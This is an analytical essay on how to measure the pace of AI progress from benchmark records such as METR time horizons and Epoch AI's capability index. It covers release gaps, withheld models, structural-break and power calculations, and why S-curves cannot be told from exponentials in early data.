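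Training aimed at the tasks in a test has the opposite effect if developers do more of it over time. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's original tasks would take people between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the best models passed through in 2025. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks, and their topics were public. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon, even without meaning to, by training it on similar problems. A METR researcher replied that other curves also produce exponential growth, which answers a separate criticism of the formula but not the concern about training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, but that does not rule out training on similar ones.

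A critic of METR's work argues in Transformer that developers train for all the major benchmarks, and that many of the benchmarks' figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses. If so, the same error could skew several trends at once.

Changes in the test set-up can also change a trend's slope, for example if evaluators give newer models better tools or more tokens. The best check is to retest old and new models under the same conditions, but this becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model. Partly for that reason, METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Its long-run trend still uses horizons measured on the old tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

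## Gaps between releases and models that are not released

Even if every score were exact, a chart of public models could show progress only on the days when a company released one. The best score to date therefore rises in steps, even if the models that companies can build improve smoothly, and an analyst who checks the chart between steps sees a flat line.

Suppose AI improves by a steady 14 points a year on ECI, and record-setting models arrive at random, six times a year on average. The chance that a gap between records lasts longer than t years is then e^(−6t), which is about 13.5% for four months. Three years contain about 18 gaps, so the chance that at least one exceeds four months is about 93%. The chance that at least one exceeds six months is about 60%. A six-month gap would look like a stall followed by a jump of 7 points, although the pace never changed. The chance of a gap longer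 than a year in those three years is only about 4%, so luck would be a poor explanation for one.

Releases aren't truly random and sometimes cluster. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. At a given average rate, clustering makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts.

The real record shows how much the choice of dates matters. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, about seven a year, and fits a trend of 14 points a year through them. In late 2025, an analyst could have found almost any pace:

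| Period in 2025 | Rise in the record | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August to 17 November | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| 7 October to 11 December | 4.8 points | 27 points |
| 7 August to 11 December | 5.1 points | 15 points |

The first period begins with GPT-5's record and ends the day before Gemini 3 Pro's. The second begins after two months of very little progress and includes two large steps. The third covers both quiet and busy months, and its pace is close to the trend.

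The longest gap in Epoch AI's data is too long to attribute to chance. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus did in February 2024, by 0.3 points. GPT-4 had started about 3 points above the trend for models of its kind, so other developers had to catch up before anyone could set a new record. Its score may also have been too high, which would have lengthened the gap, since the 90% confidence interval ran from 121 to 130. In the six and a half months after Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by 10 points.

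A gap is stronger evidence of a stall if companies keep releasing models and none of them sets a record. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, and at least 20 models came out over the next ten weeks without beating it. Many were small, cheap models that nobody would expect to set a record. The closest, Claude Opus 5, scored less than a point lower, well within the error of either score. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record above the trend, so the summer gap was not the start of a plateau.

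### GPT-5 and the size of a step

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people took it as proof that progress had slowed. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes François Fleuret of Meta, who saw a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw diminishing returns. They had some grounds for disappointment, since GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 on several coding benchmarks, and much worse than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy.

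The name "GPT-5" also led people to expect a leap like those between earlier numbered models, but OpenAI hadn't attempted one of that kind. According to Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but not with the step to GPT-5.

How large an advance GPT-5 seemed to be depended on the model people compared it with. It scored 2.5 points more on ECI than o3-pro, which was two months old, but 24 points more than the original GPT-4. Ten successive records, set by three companies, made up those 24 points. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists several OpenAI models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and describes the industry's move from giant leaps to incremental gains as a downshift in the pace of innovation. But smaller gains mean slower progress only if they don't come correspondingly more often. If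 OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same model would have seemed a much larger advance.

Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's (4.6 doublings), and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's (5.2 doublings). The advance to GPT-5 was smaller but also took less time, about 29 months compared with 33, so each doubling took a little over six months in both cases.

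Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark scores is weaker evidence. Epoch AI chose benchmarks that were well known in each period and on which the older model had scored poorly, which practically guarantees a large gain for the newer one. It also had to use different benchmarks for the two periods, because by 2025 models scored close to the maximum on most of the older ones. A few of the GPT-4 scores came from later, improved versions of GPT-4, which would make GPT-5's gain look too small.

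Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, described GPT-5 as somewhat above the trend. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that progress had felt slower for a while because releases were frequent and each step was smaller. It also argued that GPT-5 weakened the case for an explosive take-off, and predicted that benchmark scores would rise a bit more slowly from then on. But the ECI record did not rise more slowly in the ten months after GPT-5. It gained 12.5 points, a pace of about 15 points a year.

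### How frequent releases imitate faster progress

More frequent releases can also make the overall pace look faster than it is, which is why Epoch AI draws straight lines between records.

If new records come exactly every six months, the latest one is three months old on average. With progress of 14 points a year, the record score is then an average of 3.5 points below what developers can already do. If records come every month, the average shortfall is only 0.6 points. In a year when the industry moves from six-month to monthly records, the average record score rises by 14 points of real progress plus 2.9 points of catching up, which looks like an acceleration of about 20%. This effect disappears once monthly records are established, and a return to six-month intervals would produce an equally false slowdown.

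More frequent releases also raise the record score through chance. Suppose each model's ECI score has a standard error of 1.5 points, roughly what Epoch AI's intervals imply for leading models in 2026. If evaluators test two equally capable models and the errors are independent, the higher score will exceed the models' true ability by 0.8 points on average. With ten such models, the highest score will exceed it by 2.3 points on average. Releasing five times as many models would therefore add about 1.5 points to the record, more than a month of apparent progress, even if none of the models were better.

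### Scores that arrive late or not at all

A model appears on an independent chart only after someone has tested it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Its staff set up access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software to run it with, and then launch about 1,000 attempts. These should take about a day, but breakdowns often force restarts, and people must also review suspicious results.

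The wait is often much longer than two weeks. Combining METR's update log with the release dates in Epoch AI's data gives these delays:

| Model | Release | METR's result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
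| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

METR added no models between 19 December and 3 February, then added five in under three weeks. A chart that dated progress by when the scores appeared would show a pause and then a jump. Plotting each model at its release date solves that problem but leaves the most recent two or three months incomplete, so a flat line at the right-hand edge may only mean that results have not been added yet.

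Some models never get a published result. METR has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that inform its work on the risks of autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The models missing from that list in May 2026 included GPT-5.5, which had scored higher on ECI than any earlier public model. If evaluators skip the strongest model released in a given period, their chart will understate progress in that period. If they mainly test models they expect to produce striking results, they will miss the disappointing ones, and progress will look more reliable than it is.

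### Models that companies hold back

A company may also finish a model and not release it to the public. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would make it useful to attackers too.

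Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and conceded that it trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, also scored below Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Anthropic said Mythos Preview still marked the limit of what the company could do.

Anthropic's public models alone would have suggested a slowdown that spring. From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 4.8 at the end of May, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 2.8 points, a pace of 9 points a year. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 came out and scored almost 5 points more. Anthropic's internal index pointed to an acceleration that same spring. With Mythos Preview included, the recent pace was between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company split the data into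 the two periods. Anthropic cautioned that Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because most of its benchmarks had become too easy.

A restricted model can be far ahead of the public trend in a single field. Epoch AI combined cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public in April, was two to three months ahead.

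Governments can also remove models from the public frontier. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes both as configurations of one new model. The company switched both off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

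A withdrawal lowers the best score among models that people can use, but not the best score to date. In this case the best available score fell by less than a point, to that of GPT-5.5 Pro. The effect on testing could have been greater, because three days is less time than METR needs to measure a time horizon. If the ban had lasted, evaluators without early access might never have measured the model.

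OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 also came from an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, so the results are good evidence of what the model can do in mathematics. But outsiders don't know how the model performs at other work, and they can't turn a collection of proofs into an ECI score or a time horizon, so the results don't add a point to either trend.

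### How a changing lag bends the trend

Some delay between building a model and releasing it is normal. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a public announcement. If that lag stays the same, the public trend runs behind the internal one but has the same slope. If it changes, the slope changes too:

public pace = true pace × (1 − change in lag / time elapsed)

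With true progress of 14 points a year, the public record would rise as follows:

| What happens to the lag | Public pace per year |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 14 points |
| It shrinks from 7 months to 1 over two years | 17.5 points |
| It grows from 1 month to 7 over one year | 7 points |

In the last case, the pace of public progress halves for a year. This would meet a strict definition of a plateau in the public frontier, even though developers are improving their models as fast as ever.

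There are few firm figures for the lag. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results about six weeks after it began using the model. These intervals have different starting points. GPT-4 still needed further training and testing after pretraining. The o1 figure counts from November 2023, when an early version existed under the name Q*, so the finished model may have been secret for much less than ten months.

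Buck also guesses that all the private information inside an AI company would give an outside researcher about 2.5 months of foresight. This information covers safety methods and company attitudes as well as capabilities, so the figure is not an estimate of how far public models trail internal ones.

If the lag between building and releasing models did shrink after GPT-4, it explains some of the speed-up in the public record, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI's trend rose from 6 points a year for models without reasoning to 14 for reasoning models. Even if companies had cut the lag by six months during the 21 months covered by the faster trend, the true pace would still have been about 11 points a year. The secrecy around o1 affects the date of the speed-up more than its size. If OpenAI had a similarly capable model months before September 2024, the speed-up began earlier than the public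 record shows.

Buck expects competition to shorten the lag further in the near term. The lag could then grow again if one company pulled far ahead, for instance because its models were speeding up its own research, and no longer felt pressure to release them. Publicly released models would then improve more slowly while progress inside the company sped up.

### Correcting for gaps and testing claims about hidden models

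The simplest correction is to measure progress from one record to another over a period that contains several records, and to interpolate between records when comparing years. The latest record needs care because nobody yet knows how long it will stand. An analyst can report its age and how often earlier gaps between records have lasted that long.

Dating models by the end of training would remove the effect of a changing lag before release, but companies rarely publish those dates. Using earlier dates for only some models can make the measured pace less accurate. Mythos Preview was announced 61 days after Opus 4.6. Dating it to 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got their first version, would cut the interval to 19 days and make progress look three times as fast. But Opus 4.6 must also have existed inside the company before its release. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received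 in April was also much stronger than an early internal checkpoint that Epoch AI includes in its data, so the April version's score shouldn't be dated to February.

It is safer to compare public models with public models and internal models with internal ones, and to compare models of similar size and price. A company's cheap model may score no higher than its most expensive model from the year before, but that is little evidence about progress at the frontier.

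When public results stop improving, someone will usually suggest that companies have better models they haven't released. This is sometimes true, as it was in the spring of 2026, but outsiders can rarely check it at the time. The claim deserves weight if the company has published test results, let independent evaluators use the model, or released work that others can verify. METR and Epoch AI, for example, both tested Mythos Preview before its announcement. Rumours and hints from staff are much weaker evidence, whether people use them to dismiss a stall or to argue that progress is secretly accelerating.

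An analyst can also test the claim. If the public record stays flat for a year while internal progress continues at the old pace, the lag must have grown by a year, more than the entire lag Buck estimates for either GPT-4 or o1. When the company releases its best model, the record should then jump by about 14 points. If it rises by only 3, most of the missing progress never happened. The company could reply that it is holding back an even better model, but that would require an even longer lag.

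## Testing whether the pace of progress has changed

A trend line can bend by chance, even if the analyst has dated every model correctly and allowed for gaps between releases. A structural break is a date at which the underlying trend changes its slope or level. Tests for a break compare a single line through all the data with two lines, one on each side of the suspected date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test supports a break only if they fit better by more than chance would plausibly produce.

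As with any claimed plateau, the analyst has to specify the measure, scale, models, period and size of the change, and should do so before looking at the disputed data.

### Testing a date chosen beforehand

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, suits a date that comes from outside the data, such as the release of a model that people took as the start of a plateau. The analyst fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line (RSS₁). Separate lines for the points before and after the date give a second, smaller sum (RSS₂). Each line has k = 2 parameters, a level and a slope:

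F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

F measures how much the second line improves the fit, relative to the scatter that remains. If the pace never changed and the errors are independent, F is usually close to 1.

GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 is a good point at which to test for a change, because many people saw it as proof of a slowdown. Of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 in Epoch AI's data, six came out by that day and seven afterwards. Fitting one line to all 13 leaves a sum of squared residuals of 14.7, and fitting a separate line to each group leaves 8.0. F is therefore (6.7 / 2) / (8.0 / 9), or 3.8, just short of the 4.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. The slope also rises from 14 points a year to 18, whereas a plateau would lower it.

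If separate lines are fitted before and after GPT-5, the later line starts about 2.5 points below the end of the earlier one, because GPT-5 Pro was barely better than GPT-5. The best available AI doesn't suddenly get worse, so it makes more sense to force the lines to meet. The pace then rises from 12.6 points a year before GPT-5 to 15.7 after it, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.3 to +8.3 points a year. A halving of the earlier pace would be a change of −6.3, which is well outside that interval, so the records set by June 2026 are strong evidence against the stall that people thought they saw in August 2025.

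### Searching for the date

The date of a possible change is often unknown beforehand. The Quandt-Andrews test, which Richard Quandt proposed and Donald Andrews completed, tries every date in a range and keeps the largest F. The largest of many values will be high even when nothing has changed, so the threshold has to be higher. With plenty of data and one parameter that may change, F must exceed 3.8 for a date chosen beforehand. For a date found by searching the middle 70% of the data, the standard threshold is about 8.7. The standard tables assume data without a trend, so for a line fitted against time it is better to simulate many series with no break and see how large F gets.

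The search leaves out both ends of the series because a line can fit one or two points perfectly whatever the trend, so it can't detect a break in the most recent months. In a two-year series, leaving out 15% at each end means missing any change in the last three and a half months.

In an analysis of ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record and tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the data. The best fit had a hinge on 8 April 2024:

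| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI judged the break with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and its Bayesian counterpart (BIC). AIC charges 2 for every parameter, while BIC charges the logarithm of the number of data points, here 2.8:

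AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

In these formulas, k is the total number of parameters in the fit. A single line has two, while the hinged version has four because it adds a second slope and the date when the slope changes. The hinged version had the lower (better) value on both criteria, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch AI translates these gaps into evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of a break. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, the hinged version had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

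Neither criterion fully accounts for the search for a break date, because both penalize the date as if it were an ordinary parameter. But the published AIC values imply an F-statistic of about 10 for the change in slope, slightly above the standard threshold for a break date chosen by searching. The speed-up was therefore probably not due to chance alone.

The date of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. The whole interval for the date lies before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the models that people usually credit with the acceleration may have joined a faster trend already under way. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it later, to October 2024.

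A hinge can also fit the data better than a single straight line because the true path is a smooth upward curve. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not compared the hinge with an exponential.

### Predicting later releases

Epoch AI made that comparison in its next study, in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The eight were a single straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest of those five reaches infinity on a finite date.

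Curves with more parameters fit past data better almost automatically, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. For ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and measured the errors. It repeated this, adding one model at a time to the fitted data, until the data ran out. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after the fitted data ended.

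Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study established that progress had accelerated but not which kind of growth would follow.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not recently trained models for these conditions, which might explain the steady pace. An acceleration could also have gone undetected because the data cover only a short period before reasoning models.

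Out-of-sample prediction copies what a forecaster has to do, but it needs data from well after the break. In September 2024, for example, no one could have tested the curves against data on reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to data up to that month would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

### Why records are awkward data

A series that contains only record-setting models can't show a halt. If progress stopped tomorrow, no new models would be added, so the series would end on a rising point and every test would still give the old slope. The simplest remedy is to include major releases that fail to set a record. Epoch AI did this in one of four versions of its data, using the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its overall conclusions were the same in all four.

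Errors in successive records are also correlated. If one model gets a lucky score, the next record has to beat it. The models also share many benchmarks, so a misjudged benchmark can push several scores in the same direction. Epoch AI's September 2026 data contains ten non-reasoning records. The first, GPT-4's, lies 3.2 points above the straight line through them, the next five lie below it and the last four lie above it. If the errors were independent, a pattern this orderly would occur only about one time in 25.

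Correlated errors make a run of high or low scores look like a change of slope. The Chow and Quandt-Andrews tests therefore detect too many false breaks, and AIC and BIC favour models with a break too often, because all four methods treat each point as independent evidence. Corrections exist, but they are unreliable with a dozen points. In out-of-sample tests, one unusual model can distort several forecasts in a row, so a curve that forecasts better in six comparisons may have only one or two independent results in its favour.

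Filling the gaps with daily values and then using the ordinary formulas would make matters worse. The 13 reasoning records span 635 days, so counting every day as an independent observation would make the standard errors about seven times too small. Epoch AI used daily values to stop busy months from dominating its comparison, but it tested whether the ranking of the curves was stable by removing whole blocks of days, each a tenth of the data, instead of single days.

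### The current pace

In its latest full estimate, which uses data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. It fitted a straight line to the records in each group, and the two lines overlap for about six months. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

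The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, whose long-standing record flattens the line. Without GPT-4, the other nine non-reasoning records rise by about 11 points a year. One reading is that the record barely moved for a year, then rose faster from early 2024 and slightly faster again with reasoning models, which fits the break that Epoch AI's search found in April 2024. Another reading is that GPT-4's score is too high, which its wide confidence interval allows, and that the earlier pace was never as low as 6 points a year.

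The record has kept rising since the September estimate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on ECI, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the same two lead a separate index.

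Extending Epoch AI's line to Fable 5.2's release on 9 November gives a prediction of 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range, but its score and the prediction come from different editions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between the two reports, either because Epoch AI had refitted the index or because it had new results for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose, from 161 in the September data to 162 in Lee's article. If Fable 5.2's score is about 3 points higher than it would have been on the September scale, the model was only about 3 points above the line, well within the range.

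Even taken at face value, a new score of 174 raises the pace fitted to the 13 earlier records only from about 14 points a year to 15.6. The latest results are therefore evidence against a slowdown, but they don't yet establish another acceleration.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose an analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when it might have changed. Each year r models arrive, and their scores typically miss the trend by s points. The standard error of the new slope is s divided by √(Σt²), where t is each model's distance from the break in years. If rT models arrive at even intervals over T years, Σt² is about rT³/3, which gives:

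SE = s√3 / (T√(rT))

Waiting twice as long cuts the error to about a third, because there are more models and the later ones have had more time to move away from the old line. To detect a change with 80% power at the 5% level, the change has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that the estimate gets there four times out of five. With s = 2.5 points and r = 8, the results are:

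| Time since the break | Standard error of the new pace | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.2 points a year | 34 points a year |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 12 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A fall from 14 points a year to 7 therefore becomes detectable after about nine months, and a fall to 10.5 after about fourteen months. Three months of data is too little to detect even a complete halt, which is a change of only 14 points a year.

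The scatter appears to be smaller than 2.5 points in Epoch AI's data, where reasoning models typically fall about 1.2 points from the trend line and non-reasoning models about 2.0. With a scatter of 1.2 points, a halving of the pace of progress would show up after about five months.

But 1.2 is too optimistic for planning. The confidence intervals around recent records imply that individual scores have standard errors of 1.5 to 2 points, which is larger than their scatter around the line. Some of the error must therefore be shared by several models, shifting or tilting the whole line without scattering the points. Epoch AI allows for this by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, which gives a forecast range for November 2026 almost twice as wide as one based on scatter alone.

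The standard assumptions are also optimistic, because they treat the break date as known and the errors as independent. The next table shows roughly how the results change without these two assumptions, using the search threshold of 8.7 for an unknown date and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of neighbouring models.

| Assumptions (s = 2.5, r = 8) | Months to detect a fall from 14 to 7 | Months to detect a fall from 14 to 10.5 |
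|---|---|---|
| Known date, independent errors | 9 | 14 |
| Unknown date, independent errors | 11 | 17 |
| Known date, correlated errors | 11 | 19 |
| Unknown date, correlated errors | 14 | 23 |

These waiting times are still somewhat too short because nobody knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst puts the end of the old line half a point too high, the new pace will seem about 1 point a year too low after nine months. A slowdown would also make records rarer, and if only four arrived each year instead of eight, each waiting time would grow by about a quarter.

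Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of the pace and detected it much faster, within two to three months. Their simulated data contained about 60 models a year, each with scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. In the main version, the pace doubled for all models at the same moment. The random error in a model's ability was 0.05 units, or about 1.3 points on ECI's scale, while ability rose by 0.55 units a year.

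The formula above gives similar answers under the simulation's conditions. A doubling raises the pace by 14 points a year, which the formula predicts would be detected after about two months if all 60 models count and three and a half if only eight do. It also predicts that eight times as much noise would make detection take four times as long, close to the 4.1 times found in the simulation. The simulation is therefore consistent with needing nine months to detect a halving. A halving takes longer to detect because it changes the pace by only 7 points a year instead of 14, and the nine-month figure assumes about twice as much scatter.

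The simulation's detector was also easier to trigger than a significance test. It flagged an acceleration whenever the fitted slope after the break exceeded the earlier slope by a chosen factor. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2, so it would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI reported.

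### Many charts and many observers

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If people test 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real benchmarks tend to move together, so the true figure is lower, but someone can usually find one chart that has flattened and another that has risen sharply. People are also more likely to publish those two charts than the 18 that show no change.

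Checking the same chart after every release similarly raises the chance of a false alarm. For a simple average, testing ten times as data accumulates raises that chance from 5% to about 19%.

Whether AI progress appears to have slowed can depend on which benchmarks are used. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of ECI but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. People who followed only software benchmarks saw a major release that did not advance the frontier.

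Claims of acceleration have the same problem. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from the spring of 2026, examined whether Claude Mythos Preview marked a new, faster trend. On Anthropic's internal index, the model represented about six months of progress in two. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own figures to compare Mythos with other companies' models. The same result therefore looked like an acceleration when compared with earlier Anthropic models, but like ordinary progress when compared with the whole industry.

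Todd thought a lasting change was less likely than a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two major models were also above trend. The two ECI records set that spring, by GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the line that Epoch AI fitted in September. The typical distance from the line is 1.2 points, so neither is unusual.

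The best protection is to name one main measure in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence. An analyst who wants to test several can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, the significance level for each test would be 0.25% instead of 5%. Under the assumptions of the nine-month calculation, this delays detection of a halved pace by only about two months. The correction is stricter than necessary when benchmarks move together. It also can't account for tests that other people ran and never published, so a striking chart on social media deserves more suspicion than its statistics suggest.

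### Reporting an interval

A test that finds no significant slowdown may just have had too little data. Suppose that six months after a suspected break, the estimated pace is 10 points a year, down from 14. With a standard error of 4.3, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5. The fall isn't significant because the interval includes the old pace, but it also includes half that pace and an almost complete stall. It would be correct to report that the test found no significant slowdown, but the result doesn't support a claim that AI progress hasn't slowed.

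If the estimate is still 10 after 18 months, the interval has narrowed to between 8.4 and 11.6. The slowdown is now significant, and the analyst can also rule out that the pace has halved. Reporting the interval both times shows how much the evidence has changed even when the estimate stays the same.

To support a claim that progress has not slowed, an analyst needs to say what size of slowdown would matter and show that the whole interval for the current pace is above the pace that slowdown would produce. If the concern is a fall from 14 points a year to 7, the lower end of the interval has to be above 7. If the true pace is still 14, then under the same assumptions as before, the chance of meeting that standard is about 37% after six months and more than 80% after nine. Reaching an 80% chance of ruling out a fall to 10.5 takes about fourteen months, the same time it would take to detect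 that fall.

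## Telling the start of an S-curve from exponential growth

Tests for a change of pace can only detect a slowdown that has already begun. Many people who expect AI to plateau argue instead that growth may look exponential now, but every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. They are right that nothing grows forever, but it is much harder to work out from past data when growth will slow and at what level it will stop.

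### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve is the solution to this equation:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the current level, y′ is the speed at which it rises, L is the ceiling (K in the earlier formula) and k is the growth rate at the very start (formerly r). Dividing by y gives the current growth rate, g:

g = k(1 − y/L)

The damping term, in brackets, is the share of the ceiling that remains. At a tenth of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate has fallen by only 10%, and at the inflection point, halfway up, it has fallen by half. The table applies this to a time horizon that at first doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

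| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 132 days |
| 10% | 90% | 146 days |
| 25% | 75% | 175 days |
| 50% | 50% | 262 days |

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so an increase to 146 days would fall within that range. The delay is also hard to see at first, because a logistic curve with this starting rate takes 453 days to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, compared with 435 for a pure exponential. The gap widens later, when the climb from 10% to 50% takes 415 days instead of 304.

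Solving the second equation for L shows how a small error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the ceiling:

L = y / (1 − g/k)

Suppose growth has slowed to 90% of its initial rate, which puts the ceiling at 10 times the current level. An analyst who measures 80% will calculate a ceiling of 5 times the current level. One who measures 100% will find no ceiling, and one who measures 105% will conclude that growth is faster than exponential. METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which is good precision for a growth rate but not nearly enough to locate a distant ceiling.

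The same measurement error changes the estimated ceiling less at the inflection point. If the true ratio is 50% and the analyst measures anything from 40% to 60%, the estimated ceiling is between 1.7 and 2.5 times the current level.

### S-curves that match until halfway

So far the analyst has at least known that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem is worse when the type of S-curve is unknown. They replace the logistic damping term with other functions. One of these stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, and then falls in a straight line to zero:

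damping = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This curve is a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Two such curves for time horizons, with ceilings of 40 and 400 hours, could therefore follow the same path up to 20 hours, and no number of perfect measurements below that level could distinguish them. Sandberg and colleagues also drew curves that match up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights, so even an analyst who has seen the first half of an S-curve has to make an assumption about the second.

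This can happen when early growth comes from an unusual part of the population. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each with a small group and a large group that differed in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI progress could behave similarly if the early gains came mostly from easily trained skills, such as coding, and the remaining skills responded differently.

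Sandberg and colleagues cite calculations by Daly and colleagues for an ordinary logistic curve, in which early measurements were sensitive to the growth rate, k, but hardly at all to the ceiling, L. Measurements after the inflection point narrowed down L but added little about k.

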